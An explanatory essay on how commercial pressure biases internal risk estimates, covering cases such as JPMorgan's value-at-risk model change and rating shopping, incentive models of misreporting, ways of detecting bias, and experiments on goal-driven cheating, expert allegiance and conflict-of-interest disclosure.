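# How commercial pressure distorts internal evaluation and risk measurement in organisations

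## What is measured, by whom, and how a distortion can be detected

Organisations often have to estimate the harm or loss that their business may cause. A bank estimates what its investments could lose, an insurer what its claims will cost, a factory how much it pollutes, and an AI developer what damage a new model could help someone do. The person who makes the estimate usually works for the organisation or takes a fee from it, and the organisation usually gains more from one answer than from another. Researchers in economics, psychology and sociology disagree about how this affects the estimate.

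*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) uses emails, recorded calls and interviews to reconstruct how the bank changed a risk model. In late 2011 Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the bank's Chief Investment Office, designed a new model of value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on an ordinary trading day. The supervisor who ran the office's credit trading had asked for the model, and Hagan later said he had felt "under a lot of pressure" to finish quickly. The bank had told the office to lower a related risk figure so that the bank could hold less capital, and in January 2012 the traders also broke their value-at-risk limit. At the end of that month the bank switched to Hagan's model. For the same portfolio on the same day, the old model gave $132 million and the new one $66 million, which put the traders back under their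 limit. They kept buying, and the trades lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

Hagan was the *evaluator*, the person or team, in-house or external, that produces the risk estimate. His work was an *internal evaluation*, a firm's own assessment of the risks of its products, assets or operations. The $66 million was the *measured risk*, which is the reported figure, rating or finding, as opposed to the true risk. *Commercial pressure* is any gain or loss in revenue, pay, speed or standing that depends on the evaluation's result. Here it included the capital the bank could save and the trades the office could make.

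Commercial pressure can distort an evaluation when the evaluator has *discretion*, the range of methods, assumptions and judgements an evaluator may choose among without breaking a rule. This range can be wide. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had decided eleven months earlier to assume a longer duration for its deposits. This lowered its measured exposure to interest rates, although, as the Federal Reserve notes in *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet." The change to this one assumption had little support, and the bank did not test its model against past results.

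### Who the evaluator works for

Evaluators work under three arrangements. An employee depends on the firm for salary, promotion and the goodwill of colleagues. That covers a good deal of variety: Hagan answered to the trading side, while the bank's Model Review Group, which checked his model, sat in the risk division. (The group found mathematical and operational problems, asked for a plan to fix them, and approved the model before anyone had carried the plan out.)

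An outside evaluator whom the firm pays, such as its auditor, depends on the firm for the next contract rather than for a salary. If the firm also chooses the evaluator or method, it can pick the one that gives the most welcome answer, which is called *evaluator shopping*. This can distort the result if evaluators differ and the firm hires the lenient ones, even if none of them changes a judgement.

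In the remaining arrangement, someone other than the firm pays the evaluator. The payer may be a government, a pool to which all firms contribute, or the investors who will rely on a rating. The firm then no longer controls the fee, but the evaluator is not necessarily impartial. An expert hired by the opposing side in a lawsuit, for example, faces commercial pressure to find against the firm. Choosing the evaluator is also separate from paying it, so a regulator can assign an auditor and still bill the firm.

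### Why a biased estimate looks like an honest mistake

The Hagan episode can be read in two ways. The subcommittee concluded that a key reason for the new model was to get lower figures, and it had good evidence. In December 2011 Hagan's supervisor had sent the head of the office a plan to cut the capital-related figure by $13 billion, more than half of it through changes to models. The bank denied that it had changed the value-at-risk model to give traders more room, and Hagan and the traders believed that the old model overstated the risk. Losses should exceed this kind of value-at-risk figure on about 5 trading days in 100, but Hagan told investigators that the bank's losses had not exceeded it once in the previous year. This is evidence that the old model overstated the risk of the positions the bank held at the time, but the office tripled the size of the portfolio in the first three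 months of 2012. Calculation errors probably also lowered the new figure. Hagan had written that his method should tend to give higher values, and he was very surprised when investigators told him that it had halved them.

Pressure, sincere belief and error all pushed the same number in the same direction. This is common because nobody can look up the true risk on the day of the report, when the events it concerns have not happened yet. Rare events may take decades to occur, and even then a single event is little evidence of whether the estimate was right. A house given a 1% chance of flooding this year may flood, and the 1% may still have been correct.

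It helps to write the problem down. Let

m = r + b + e

where m is the measured risk, r the true risk, b the lean that commercial pressure causes, and e honest error. An outsider sees only m. If honest errors scatter evenly around zero, they cancel over many reports and the lean remains. But honest errors need not scatter. When a whole profession uses the same mistaken assumption, every e points the same way, and the average looks just like a lean. A better sign of b is that it *moves with the stakes*: it should grow when the evaluator or the firm has more to gain, which an innocent mistake has no reason to do.

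### Five ways to look for a lean

*Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz, 2012) surveys economic research on detecting hidden conduct, such as road builders skimping on materials and surgeons performing unnecessary heart operations. Researchers have five main methods for detecting a distorted risk estimate, and the same example can illustrate all of them. Suppose a company makes electric heaters and can legally sell a design only if at most 10 units in 1,000 develop a dangerous fault within a year. For one design, the company's evaluator reports a rate of 8 in 1,000.

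The obvious way to detect a distortion is to wait and do an *outcome check*, which compares a risk estimate with what later happened. Suppose the evaluator reported 8 faults per 1,000 heaters, and 12 of the 1,000 sold turn out faulty. Even if the estimate were right, luck alone would produce 12 or more faults about one time in nine. Now suppose the evaluator reported the same rate for each of fifty designs, the company sold 1,000 units of each, and 600 of the 50,000 failed instead of the expected 400. Luck no longer explains the difference, unless something like a very cold winter affected all the designs at once. The method suits insurers well, because they revise their first estimates of claims costs for years as the bills come in.

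Comparing reported risks with later outcomes can make honest evaluations look distorted. Suppose every heater design has a true failure rate of 10, and an unbiased but imprecise test reads 7 half the time and 13 the other half. The company sells only the designs that read 7. A year later, researchers compare those readings with the actual rate of 10 and conclude that the evaluators understated the danger by nearly a third. In fact, the evaluators reported their results honestly, and the gap arose because the company selected designs whose tests happened to read low. Outcomes can also make an accurate warning look exaggerated. If an evaluator correctly warns of a rate of 15 and the company adds a safety switch, few heaters fail and the warning seems too high.

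A *backcheck*, an independent second measurement of the same thing at nearly the same time, avoids the wait. If a second laboratory tests the heater ten days later and gets 12, at least one of the two results is wrong. If it gets a higher figure than the company's evaluator for 35 designs out of 40, random error is a poor explanation, because it would make the second figure higher only about half the time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, used backchecks on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, sending engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The method works only if the quantity can be measured twice, which rules out most forecasts, and if the second measurer is no more biased than the first. The results can also differ because of timing, since a plant that knows when the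 auditor is coming can run its filters that day, and an unannounced backcheck will then find more pollution than an honest auditor did.

Two accurate measurements may differ for innocent reasons, but a gap between them is stronger evidence of distortion if it widens when the reporter has more to gain. Jonathan Zinman and Eric Zitzewitz found that ski resorts reported more snowfall than government weather stations did. A resort may simply get more snow than the nearest station. But the gap widened at weekends, especially at resorts within driving distance of a big city, according to Dartmouth's profile *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013). Snow doesn't fall more heavily at weekends, but resorts have more reason to exaggerate then because that is when skiers arrive.

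Sometimes researchers have no second measurement, only a set of reports and a threshold. They can then look for *bunching*, an unnatural pile of reported values just on the permitted side of the threshold. Suppose 200 heater designs are sorted by reported fault rate. If there are about 12 designs in each one-point band from 5 up to 9, then 40 between 9 and 10, and 2 between 10 and 11, the legal limit of 10 is affecting the reported rates. The method requires no knowledge of the true risk, but the pile has more than one possible cause. Engineers may have improved the worse designs until they just passed and then stopped, because further safety costs money. Or the company may have repeated each test until it got a reading under 10, so that every reading is genuine but the selection is biased. Researchers also cannot tell from bunching *which* of the 40 reports are false, and an evaluator who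 quietly takes 3 points off every design's fault rate leaves no unusual pile. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found reports crowded just below the pollution standard, but they needed the backchecks to establish that true emissions were typically higher.

Another approach is to hold the case fixed and vary the evaluator. Suppose six engineers assess the same test records for one heater. Three work for the manufacturer and put the rate at 7, 8 and 9; three work for an insurer that would pay for the fires and put it at 11, 12 and 13. Because the evidence was the same, the average gap of 4 points has to come from the engineers. Psychologists speak of an *allegiance effect* when an expert's judgement shifts towards the side that hired the expert. But the gap could arise without any such shift if the manufacturer picked engineers who were already lenient. The gap also doesn't show which side is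 right, since the true rate could be 8, 12 or something else. If all six worked for manufacturers, they might agree closely and all be wrong. This kind of comparison occurs naturally in credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia on companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

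When researchers cannot control who evaluates what, they try to rule out innocent explanations one at a time. Jonathan Reuter and Zitzewitz found that personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds that advertised in them, even after accounting for the funds' past returns and expenses. The result is persuasive, but a critic can always argue that the editors saw some quality in the funds that the researchers did not.

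*Random assignment* of evaluators addresses that critic's objection. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 200 heater designs. For heads, the manufacturer picks and pays the evaluator as usual; for tails, a regulator assigns one and pays a flat fee from a common fund. If the first group of reports averages 8 and the second 11, the arrangement probably caused the difference, because the coin made the two groups of heaters alike apart from chance. Of the five methods, this one gives the strongest evidence of cause. However, the assigned evaluators might be overstating to look strict, so the researcher needs a backcheck to know which group came nearer the truth. The experiment also tests the whole arrangement at once. Duflo and colleagues changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and whether anyone checked, and they say that their experiment cannot separate the effects of these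 changes and that the results may not carry over to other sectors. Such experiments are rare because a regulator has to agree to run one.

None of the five methods directly shows what an evaluator knew or intended. A researcher can establish that reports are biased, and even that a payment caused the bias, without learning whether the evaluator was aware of it. Emails and recorded calls sometimes reveal this, as they partly did at JPMorgan Chase, but investigators usually obtain them only after a disaster, so the cases with the best evidence about motive are unrepresentative.

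### Which way the distortion runs, and four views of its cause

Most of the examples so far involve *understatement*, where measured risk is lower than the best available evidence supports. *Overstatement*, where measured risk is higher than that evidence supports, is just as possible. An insurer that sets aside too much for future claims reports a smaller profit now and a larger one later, which it may prefer. An evaluator who expects to be blamed for a missed danger but not for a false alarm has reason to overstate the risk. Researchers who test only for understatement will miss such cases or mistake them for prudence.

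There are four competing views of what causes the distortion. The first is that evaluators know the more accurate figure but report the more profitable one. The second is that they are honest but biased without noticing. The third is that the organisation accepts a little more risk each time nothing goes wrong, so its standard shifts without anyone deciding to change it. The fourth is that pressure exists, but reputation, legal liability and expertise keep its effect small. The views differ on whether evaluators know they are distorting the figures, whether paying for accuracy would fix the problem, whether the distortion begins as soon as money is involved or builds up over years, and how much of it remains where customers and courts can check the figures.

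## The view that evaluators report what they are rewarded for

Economists usually start by assuming that an evaluator knows the more accurate figure and reports whichever figure benefits them most. A false report may bring a bonus or a renewed contract. But the evaluator has to justify the figure, and may suffer a bad conscience, a damaged reputation, or punishment. On this view the evaluator need not be unusually dishonest. The distortion depends on how the benefits of a false report compare with its drawbacks, which a small model can make exact.

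### How far an evaluator shades

Let θ be the true risk and r the figure the evaluator reports. (In the earlier equation r was the true risk; from here on it is the report.) The evaluator earns a reward w for each unit by which the report falls below the truth. Misreporting costs (k/2)(r − θ)², where k is larger the harder it is to defend a false figure. The evaluator therefore chooses r to make

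w(θ − r) − (k/2)(r − θ)²

as large as possible. Lowering the report a little further always earns w per unit, but the cost per unit is k(θ − r), which rises as the report moves away from the truth. The evaluator stops where the two are equal, and so

r = θ − w/k

Suppose a heater design has a true fault rate of 13 per 1,000, with w = 4 and k = 2. The evaluator reports 11, earning 8 at a cost of 4. Doubling the reward doubles the understatement, and doubling k halves it. Discretion lowers k, because an evaluator who can choose among many accepted methods can defend a low figure more easily than one who must follow a fixed procedure.

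Because the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the distance from the truth, a small departure carries almost no penalty, and even a tiny reward leads the evaluator to shade the report a little. This follows from the formula and isn't a finding about people. If every lie, however small, caused the evaluator a fixed amount of guilt, small rewards would have no effect.

The formula also covers evaluators who earn more when the risk looks high. Their w is negative, so r lies above θ. A reader who knows w and k can recover θ by adding w/k to r, but in practice readers rarely know either value, and both differ between evaluators.

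### Thresholds, checks and fines

Often a firm gains nothing from each unit of lower risk and only needs to pass a test. Replace w with a prize V for any report at or below a threshold T. An evaluator whose true figure is below T has no reason to lie. One whose true figure is above T can win the prize by reporting exactly T, since going lower would cost more and earn nothing extra. This pays whenever

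(k/2)(θ − T)² < V

With T = 10, k = 2 and V = 9, the condition becomes (θ − 10)² < 9, so the evaluator reports every true value between 10 and 13 as 10. If 12 heater designs fall in each one-point band from 10 to 13, all 36 appear at exactly 10 and none between 10 and 13, a pattern called bunching. Real data are rarely this clean, because k varies and some evaluators with a true value of 11 will report 11. Bunching also destroys information that a constant lean preserves, because nobody can tell from a report of 10 whether the true rate is 10 or 12.9.

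If a check exposes a false report with probability q and the fine is F, lying costs an extra qF on average. A 20% chance of a fine of 20 adds 4 to the cost, so shading is now profitable only up to a true value of about 12.2.

| True rate | Cost of reporting 10, without checks | Report without checks | Report with a 20% chance of a fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | no reason to shade | 9 | 9 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
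| 12 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 12.5 | 6.25 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 14 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

A fine of 45 at the same odds would stop the shading, because the expected fine would equal the prize. In the version with a reward per unit, a flat fine doesn't change the amount of shading until it is large enough to stop it completely, while a fine of f for each unit of misstatement reduces the amount gradually, to (w − qf)/k.

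The evaluator in the table reports the worst design honestly, because the prize is the same for everyone and the lie would have to be large. This changes if a false report helps the firm avoid a penalty that grows as its true figure worsens. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution standard, so the dirtiest plants had the most to gain from a false report. They also suggest that reported readings crowd just below the standard partly because such readings probably attract less attention than very clean ones.

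Bank regulation combines rewards and penalties in a similar way. Banks must hold capital, which is money of their own that can absorb losses. A bank that uses its own risk model can hold less capital if it reports less risk. Sizova (2021), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, notes that without penalties every bank would report the lowest risk possible. In her model a bank pays a penalty only if its investment fails, so its expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the true chance of failure. To get honest reports, the regulator must set penalties so that a bank reporting slightly less risk loses as much in expected penalties as it saves in capital. This means the penalty for failure must be largest for the banks that reported the least risk.

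Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely an investment is to default, have less to fear from the law. US agencies had won most of the cases against them when Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled their incentives, so the penalty in the model is lost future business. An agency inspects an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability p. The inspection gives the right answer with probability e. The company selling the investment (the issuer) pays a rating fee φ only if it publishes the rating, and it has no reason to publish a bad one. If the inspection points to a bad investment, an honest rating therefore earns no rating fee. A false good rating earns φ, but with probability ep the investment defaults, investors realise that the agency lied, and the agency loses future profits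 worth π. It inflates the rating when

φ > epπ

If p is 0.2 and e is 0.9, an agency that lies expects to lose 18% of its future profits. With $10 million of future profits at stake, it will lie for any fee above $1.8 million. Issuers will pay more when more investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues think such investors are more common in booms, so they expect ratings to be inflated more in good years. If issuers had to pay the whole fee before the inspection, the agency would have no reason to lie, since it would earn the same whatever it found. But Bolton and colleagues warn that it might then have less reason to inspect carefully.

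### Shopping among honest evaluators

A firm can get an understated risk figure even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators independently estimate the same risk, their errors follow a normal distribution centred on the true value with standard deviation σ, and the firm publishes only the lowest estimate. That figure is above the true value only if all three estimates are, which happens one time in eight. On average it is about 0.85σ below the true value. With five evaluators the gap is about 1.16σ.

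If a heater has a true fault rate of 11, the legal limit is 10 and estimates have a standard deviation of 2, one honest evaluator would pass it 31% of the time. If the manufacturer asks three evaluators, the chance that at least one passes it is 67%, and with five it is 84%. If the manufacturer publishes only the lowest estimate, the average published figure falls from 11 to 9.3 with three evaluators and 8.7 with five. Fining dishonest evaluators would not help, because all of these evaluators are honest. The same arithmetic applies to a single evaluator who runs five defensible models and reports the lowest result, although that result will be closer to the true rate on average if the models share data and assumptions and so make the same errors.

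The gap grows with σ, the amount by which honest evaluators disagree. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why inflated ratings became a serious problem only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, even though issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s. In their 2009 model, the agencies' forecasts are unbiased throughout, but assets become more complex. Agencies then disagree more about what an asset is worth, so issuers gain more from shopping for ratings.

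Rating shopping does little harm to investors who know about it. An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could add 0.85σ back. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, sophisticated investors treat a missing rating as possible bad news, while naive ones ignore it. A second agency adds information but also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating, so it can leave investors worse off, provided both agencies are as honest as the single one would have been. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on." Bolton and colleagues recommend paying agencies in advance and publishing every rating they produce.

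### Pay that crowds out checking

Rewards can also distort a measurement by changing how evaluators spend their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

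Suppose an evaluator splits the week between finishing risk reports, which the manager counts, and looking for mistakes in them, which the manager cannot see. The two tasks are equally tiring. On a flat salary, the evaluator has no financial reason to prefer either. If the manager pays a bonus of $100 per report, every hour of checking costs the evaluator part of a bonus, and a larger bonus raises that cost.

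Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure some output well and employees respond strongly to incentives. The case for rewarding one task weakens as other tasks competing for the employee's time become harder to measure. They also show that the employer can do better by giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. In risk evaluation, that would mean the person who checks the estimate has no bonus for meeting the launch date.

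Skipped checks make estimates less precise and can indirectly make them too low. Imprecision increases σ, which increases the gain from shopping. An evaluator short of time may also recheck only the results that will cause trouble, leaving errors in the firm's favour uncorrected. Hagan's hurriedly built model at JPMorgan Chase went into use with errors that probably lowered its risk figure.

### Experiments with performance targets

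In the models of shading and of inflated ratings, people knowingly misreport if they gain by it. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested this assumption with 154 students and a word game. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make words from seven letters. The researchers asked 57 students to do their best. They set 44 others a goal of nine words a round, which about one in ten people had managed in a pilot study. The remaining 53 had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

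The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to report whether they had made nine valid words. Those in the paid group took their earnings from an envelope of cash. Everyone put workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, so cheating seemed impossible to detect. But each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, and the researchers used those letters to match each workbook to its answer sheet.

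| Group | Students who overstated at least once | Overstatements in rounds with eight valid words |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Goal of nine words | 22.7% | 34.5% |
| Goal of nine words and $2 a round | 30.2% | 48.5% |

The right-hand column fits the threshold model well, since a student one word short needs only a small lie. Students with a goal who sometimes lied and sometimes admitted missing it averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they reported truthfully. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the false claims, because careless students should also sometimes have failed to claim rounds they had won. Students with goals, unlike the do-your-best group, erred mostly in their own favour.

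The results fit less well with the idea that money drives the lying. The paid group did not overstate significantly more than the group with an unpaid goal, although 97 students are too few to rule out a moderate difference. If a goal alone is enough to prompt lying, the prize V must include the satisfaction of hitting a target. But the evidence that a goal alone is enough is weak. When the share of students who lied is compared between the unpaid-goal group and the group told to do their best, the p-value is 0.048 on a one-sided test and would be about 0.10 on the more usual two-sided test. Conscience also mattered, since about 70% of the paid students never overstated even though they had no reason to expect a check. Only one student took money, a dollar, for a round without also claiming to have met the goal.

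Later experiments gave mixed results. Welsh and Ordóñez (2014), in *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, compared high, low, rising, falling and do-your-best goals over several rounds. They concluded that a series of demanding goals wears down self-control and so leads to cheating. Keith (2018) repeated and extended a US experiment, apparently this one, with 101 participants, who completed five rounds of a search task with consistently high goals, rising goals or instructions to do their best. She did not find the expected effects on unethical behaviour, but with only about 34 people per group she could have missed a modest effect. Because she also tested a series of goals and did not repeat the word game, her findings are stronger evidence against the self-control explanation than against the 2004 result.

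Researchers also disagree about why targets lead to cheating. *Motivated to disengage*, a later paper on commitment to goals, argues that potential rewards are an incomplete explanation. It looks instead at moral disengagement, the ways people persuade themselves that their usual standards do not apply. Schweitzer and colleagues had measured their students' commitment before the game and found no significant difference between those who went on to lie and those who did not. None of these researchers claims that firms should abolish targets. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues accept that hundreds of studies show that specific, challenging goals improve performance.

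### What should happen if the view is right

The word game shows that some people will lie to meet a target. It doesn't show how much of the distortion in real risk estimates is lying because, unlike a student counting words, someone estimating a rare failure often doesn't know the right answer. Researchers can investigate this by testing the model's predictions about real evaluators. The bias in their reports should grow with the money at stake and the evaluator's discretion, shrink when someone is likely to check, and follow the direction of the reward. Schweitzer and colleagues cite the US retailer Sears, which set difficult sales goals for service advisers at its car repair shops in the early 1990s. These goals rewarded finding faults, and the shops overstated how many there were. California regulators found that the shops did unnecessary repairs 90% of the time.

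The view's riskiest prediction is that reports should become more accurate as soon as accuracy is better rewarded, because evaluators who already know the more accurate figure need no new training, data or methods to report it. An evaluator who sincerely believes the low figure has no better one to report, so a bonus for accuracy would change much less.

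## The view that honest evaluators lean without noticing

Many psychologists think that evaluators who report biased figures usually believe them. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that the main problem in auditing was unconscious bias rather than fraud, and that even honest and meticulous auditors could distort a client's figures. They were writing soon after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used the term *moral seduction* for the process in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually and most professionals don't notice them.

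### How an honest judgement becomes biased

The process starts with a question that has more than one defensible answer. Suppose a sports shop sells 12,000 lifetime memberships at $70 each. It receives $840,000 but will owe the members discounts for years, so only part of the money is this year's revenue. An auditor who expects members to stay for ten years might count $84,000, and one who expects them to stay for four might count $210,000.

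The auditor also has reasons to favour the client. The client's managers hire and fire the auditor, and many auditors later take jobs with companies they have audited. Audit firms also sell their clients other services, which by 1999 brought in 70% of the major firms' profits. Researchers disagree about whether these extra fees bias audits. But the psychologists argue that even a superficial tie to one side, financial or not, leads people to interpret ambiguous information in its favour.

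People who want a particular conclusion tend to accept the evidence for it and look for faults in the evidence against it. This can bias a result even when every reported reading is genuine. Suppose a heater's true fault rate is 10 per 1,000, and each test reads 8 or 12 with equal chance. The evaluator accepts every 8. A 12 looks suspicious, so the evaluator repeats the test and reports the second reading. These second readings average 10, so the reported readings average 9 overall. The evaluator may even feel unusually careful for having run extra tests.

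Small concessions make it harder to object later. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues imagine an auditor who accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier approval. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are hiding the violation together. The threat of a distant and uncertain lawsuit may not stop this, because objecting would certainly anger the client right away.

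They offer this sequence as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. By the end of it the auditor is lying knowingly, so unnoticed bias would explain only how some frauds begin. Some people at Andersen also noticed a problem. The firm had an internal group that was supposed to hold its auditors to high standards, but senior managers overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

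### The Murrie experiment

Better evidence comes from forensic psychologists, who assess how dangerous offenders are. By 2013, twenty US states allowed courts to keep some sex offenders confined after their sentences ended, based partly on such assessments. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) note in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* that the state's experts in these cases had reported much higher psychopathy scores than the defence's. But lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, which could explain the gap.

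Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, assigned experts to the prosecution or defence at random instead of letting lawyers choose them. They offered psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in two risk instruments if they would return to score case files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up, and 108 came back three weeks later. Each then spent about 15 minutes with a man posing as the lawyer on a large case. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He made slightly partisan remarks, and might tell the defence group, for example, that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. Both groups scored the same files, and each expert earned $400. Four experts guessed that the case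 was a sham, and the researchers discarded their scores.

One of the instruments was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. The evaluator gives an offender 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 traits, and a total of 30 or more is usually taken to indicate psychopathy. Several of the traits require judgement, such as whether the person is glib or superficially charming, but two raters in research settings still score within two points of each other 92% of the time. The other instrument, the Static-99R, is more mechanical. The evaluator adds up scores for ten items, mostly facts such as the offender's age and past convictions.

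In *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), the prosecution group's average psychopathy score was about three points higher than the defence group's on each of the three main files. When every prosecution expert was compared with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court, the prosecution expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairings. The checklist's normal measurement error would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. The Static-99R showed a similar but weaker pattern, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of four files.

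The researchers measured the shift with *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The largest *d* was 0.85. If scores are normally distributed, the average prosecution expert then gives a higher score than about 80% of defence experts, though in a random pairing the defence expert would still give the higher score about 27% of the time.

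The contrast between 29% and 3% exaggerates the effect of allegiance, because these experts were apparently less consistent, even apart from allegiance, than the checklist's norms suggest. Assuming roughly normal scores, an average gap of three points could put 29% of pairings above six points only if experts on the same side also differed considerably. With that much variation, about 13% of pairings would have exceeded six points without any allegiance. The remaining effect is still large, and in a real case six points could move an offender across the cut-off of 30.

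The same kind of pressure raised measured risk on one side and lowered it on the other, as evaluators leaned towards what their clients wanted to hear. Nobody knows the offenders' true scores, so either side or both may have been wrong. But the result is evidence against assuming that paid evaluators always make risks look small.

### Whether paying for accuracy removes the bias

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the incentive model's prediction that reports improve as soon as accuracy is rewarded. They began with a simpler study of 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. The auditors read five hypothetical cases with no clear answer, including one about a shop that had counted all the money from lifetime memberships at once. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those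 hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those hired by the investor (p = 0.037).

The gap is modest, but the auditors had reason to be on guard against bias, because they had recently left Andersen and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had suggested that people lean more when they approve someone else's figure than when they produce their own, but the auditors who had to work out a figure before judging the company's showed no detectable difference. The 2002 article apparently used the same study, since Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* also mentions 139 auditors and five cases. The two publications therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence.

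The test with pay for accuracy used 112 members of the public, in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, and each had an agent who advised them on its value. The agents then wrote private estimates that only the researchers would see. They were paid an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight professors, so they had a reason to drop any exaggeration they had made for their client. Still, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected their estimates, but they thought the effect was small. The sellers' agents believed it had raised theirs by $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents believed it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Those effects add up to about $1 million, while the gap between the two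 groups' average estimates was nearly $8 million.

The researchers also varied how the agents earned their fees. Some received a flat $9, some received a share of the client's result, and some could hope for future business from the client. The payment method did not significantly affect the private estimates, and even agents on a flat fee leaned towards their clients. This fits poorly with the incentive model, in which bias grows with the reward. But the study had only 56 agents across the three payment schemes, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

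In a follow-up, every agent received a flat fee, and the private estimates still differed by about $5 million. Agents could double their $3 bonus by betting that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the panel's. More than half took the bet, although only a quarter of all the agents were that close.

These agents seem to have believed their estimates, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because they may have cared more about staying consistent with the advice they had just given than about a few dollars. They also faced no penalty for fraud, unlike working auditors.

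### Why disclosing a conflict can make advice worse

Regulators often respond to conflicts of interest by requiring advisers to disclose them, so that listeners can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that this can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes their main experiment, in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value, earning more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. All the advisers then gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. The jars held $18.16 on average.

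| | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4, but estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount the advice, and may feel less guilty because estimators have been warned. Estimators adjust too little because a number influences their guess even when they know it is unreliable.

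The students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. To address this weakness, the researchers ran a second study with 261 people and four local houses, whose prices the participants could judge better. The houses had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $204,000. Those who gained from high guesses suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it.

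The coin experiment is poor evidence for unnoticed bias. The advisers' private estimates differed little between the three groups (p = 0.18), so most of the exaggeration was deliberate. But the agents valuing a company were biased even in their private estimates, perhaps because they had a client to serve and a vaguer question to answer. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also suggest that people who exaggerate out of loyalty may resolve the conflict by coming to believe what they said, whereas people who do it for money can tell themselves the money was the reason. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

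Later studies found conditions in which disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and listeners learned how earlier advice had turned out. Church and Kuang found that it did so when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found the same when the adviser's profession had a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to recognise. In the first two, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but Church and Kuang partly agree. In their experiment, bad advice always led to a penalty if the listener asked for one, and they acknowledge that the threat might be weaker elsewhere. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping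 a Clean Reputation*, again used coin jars, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

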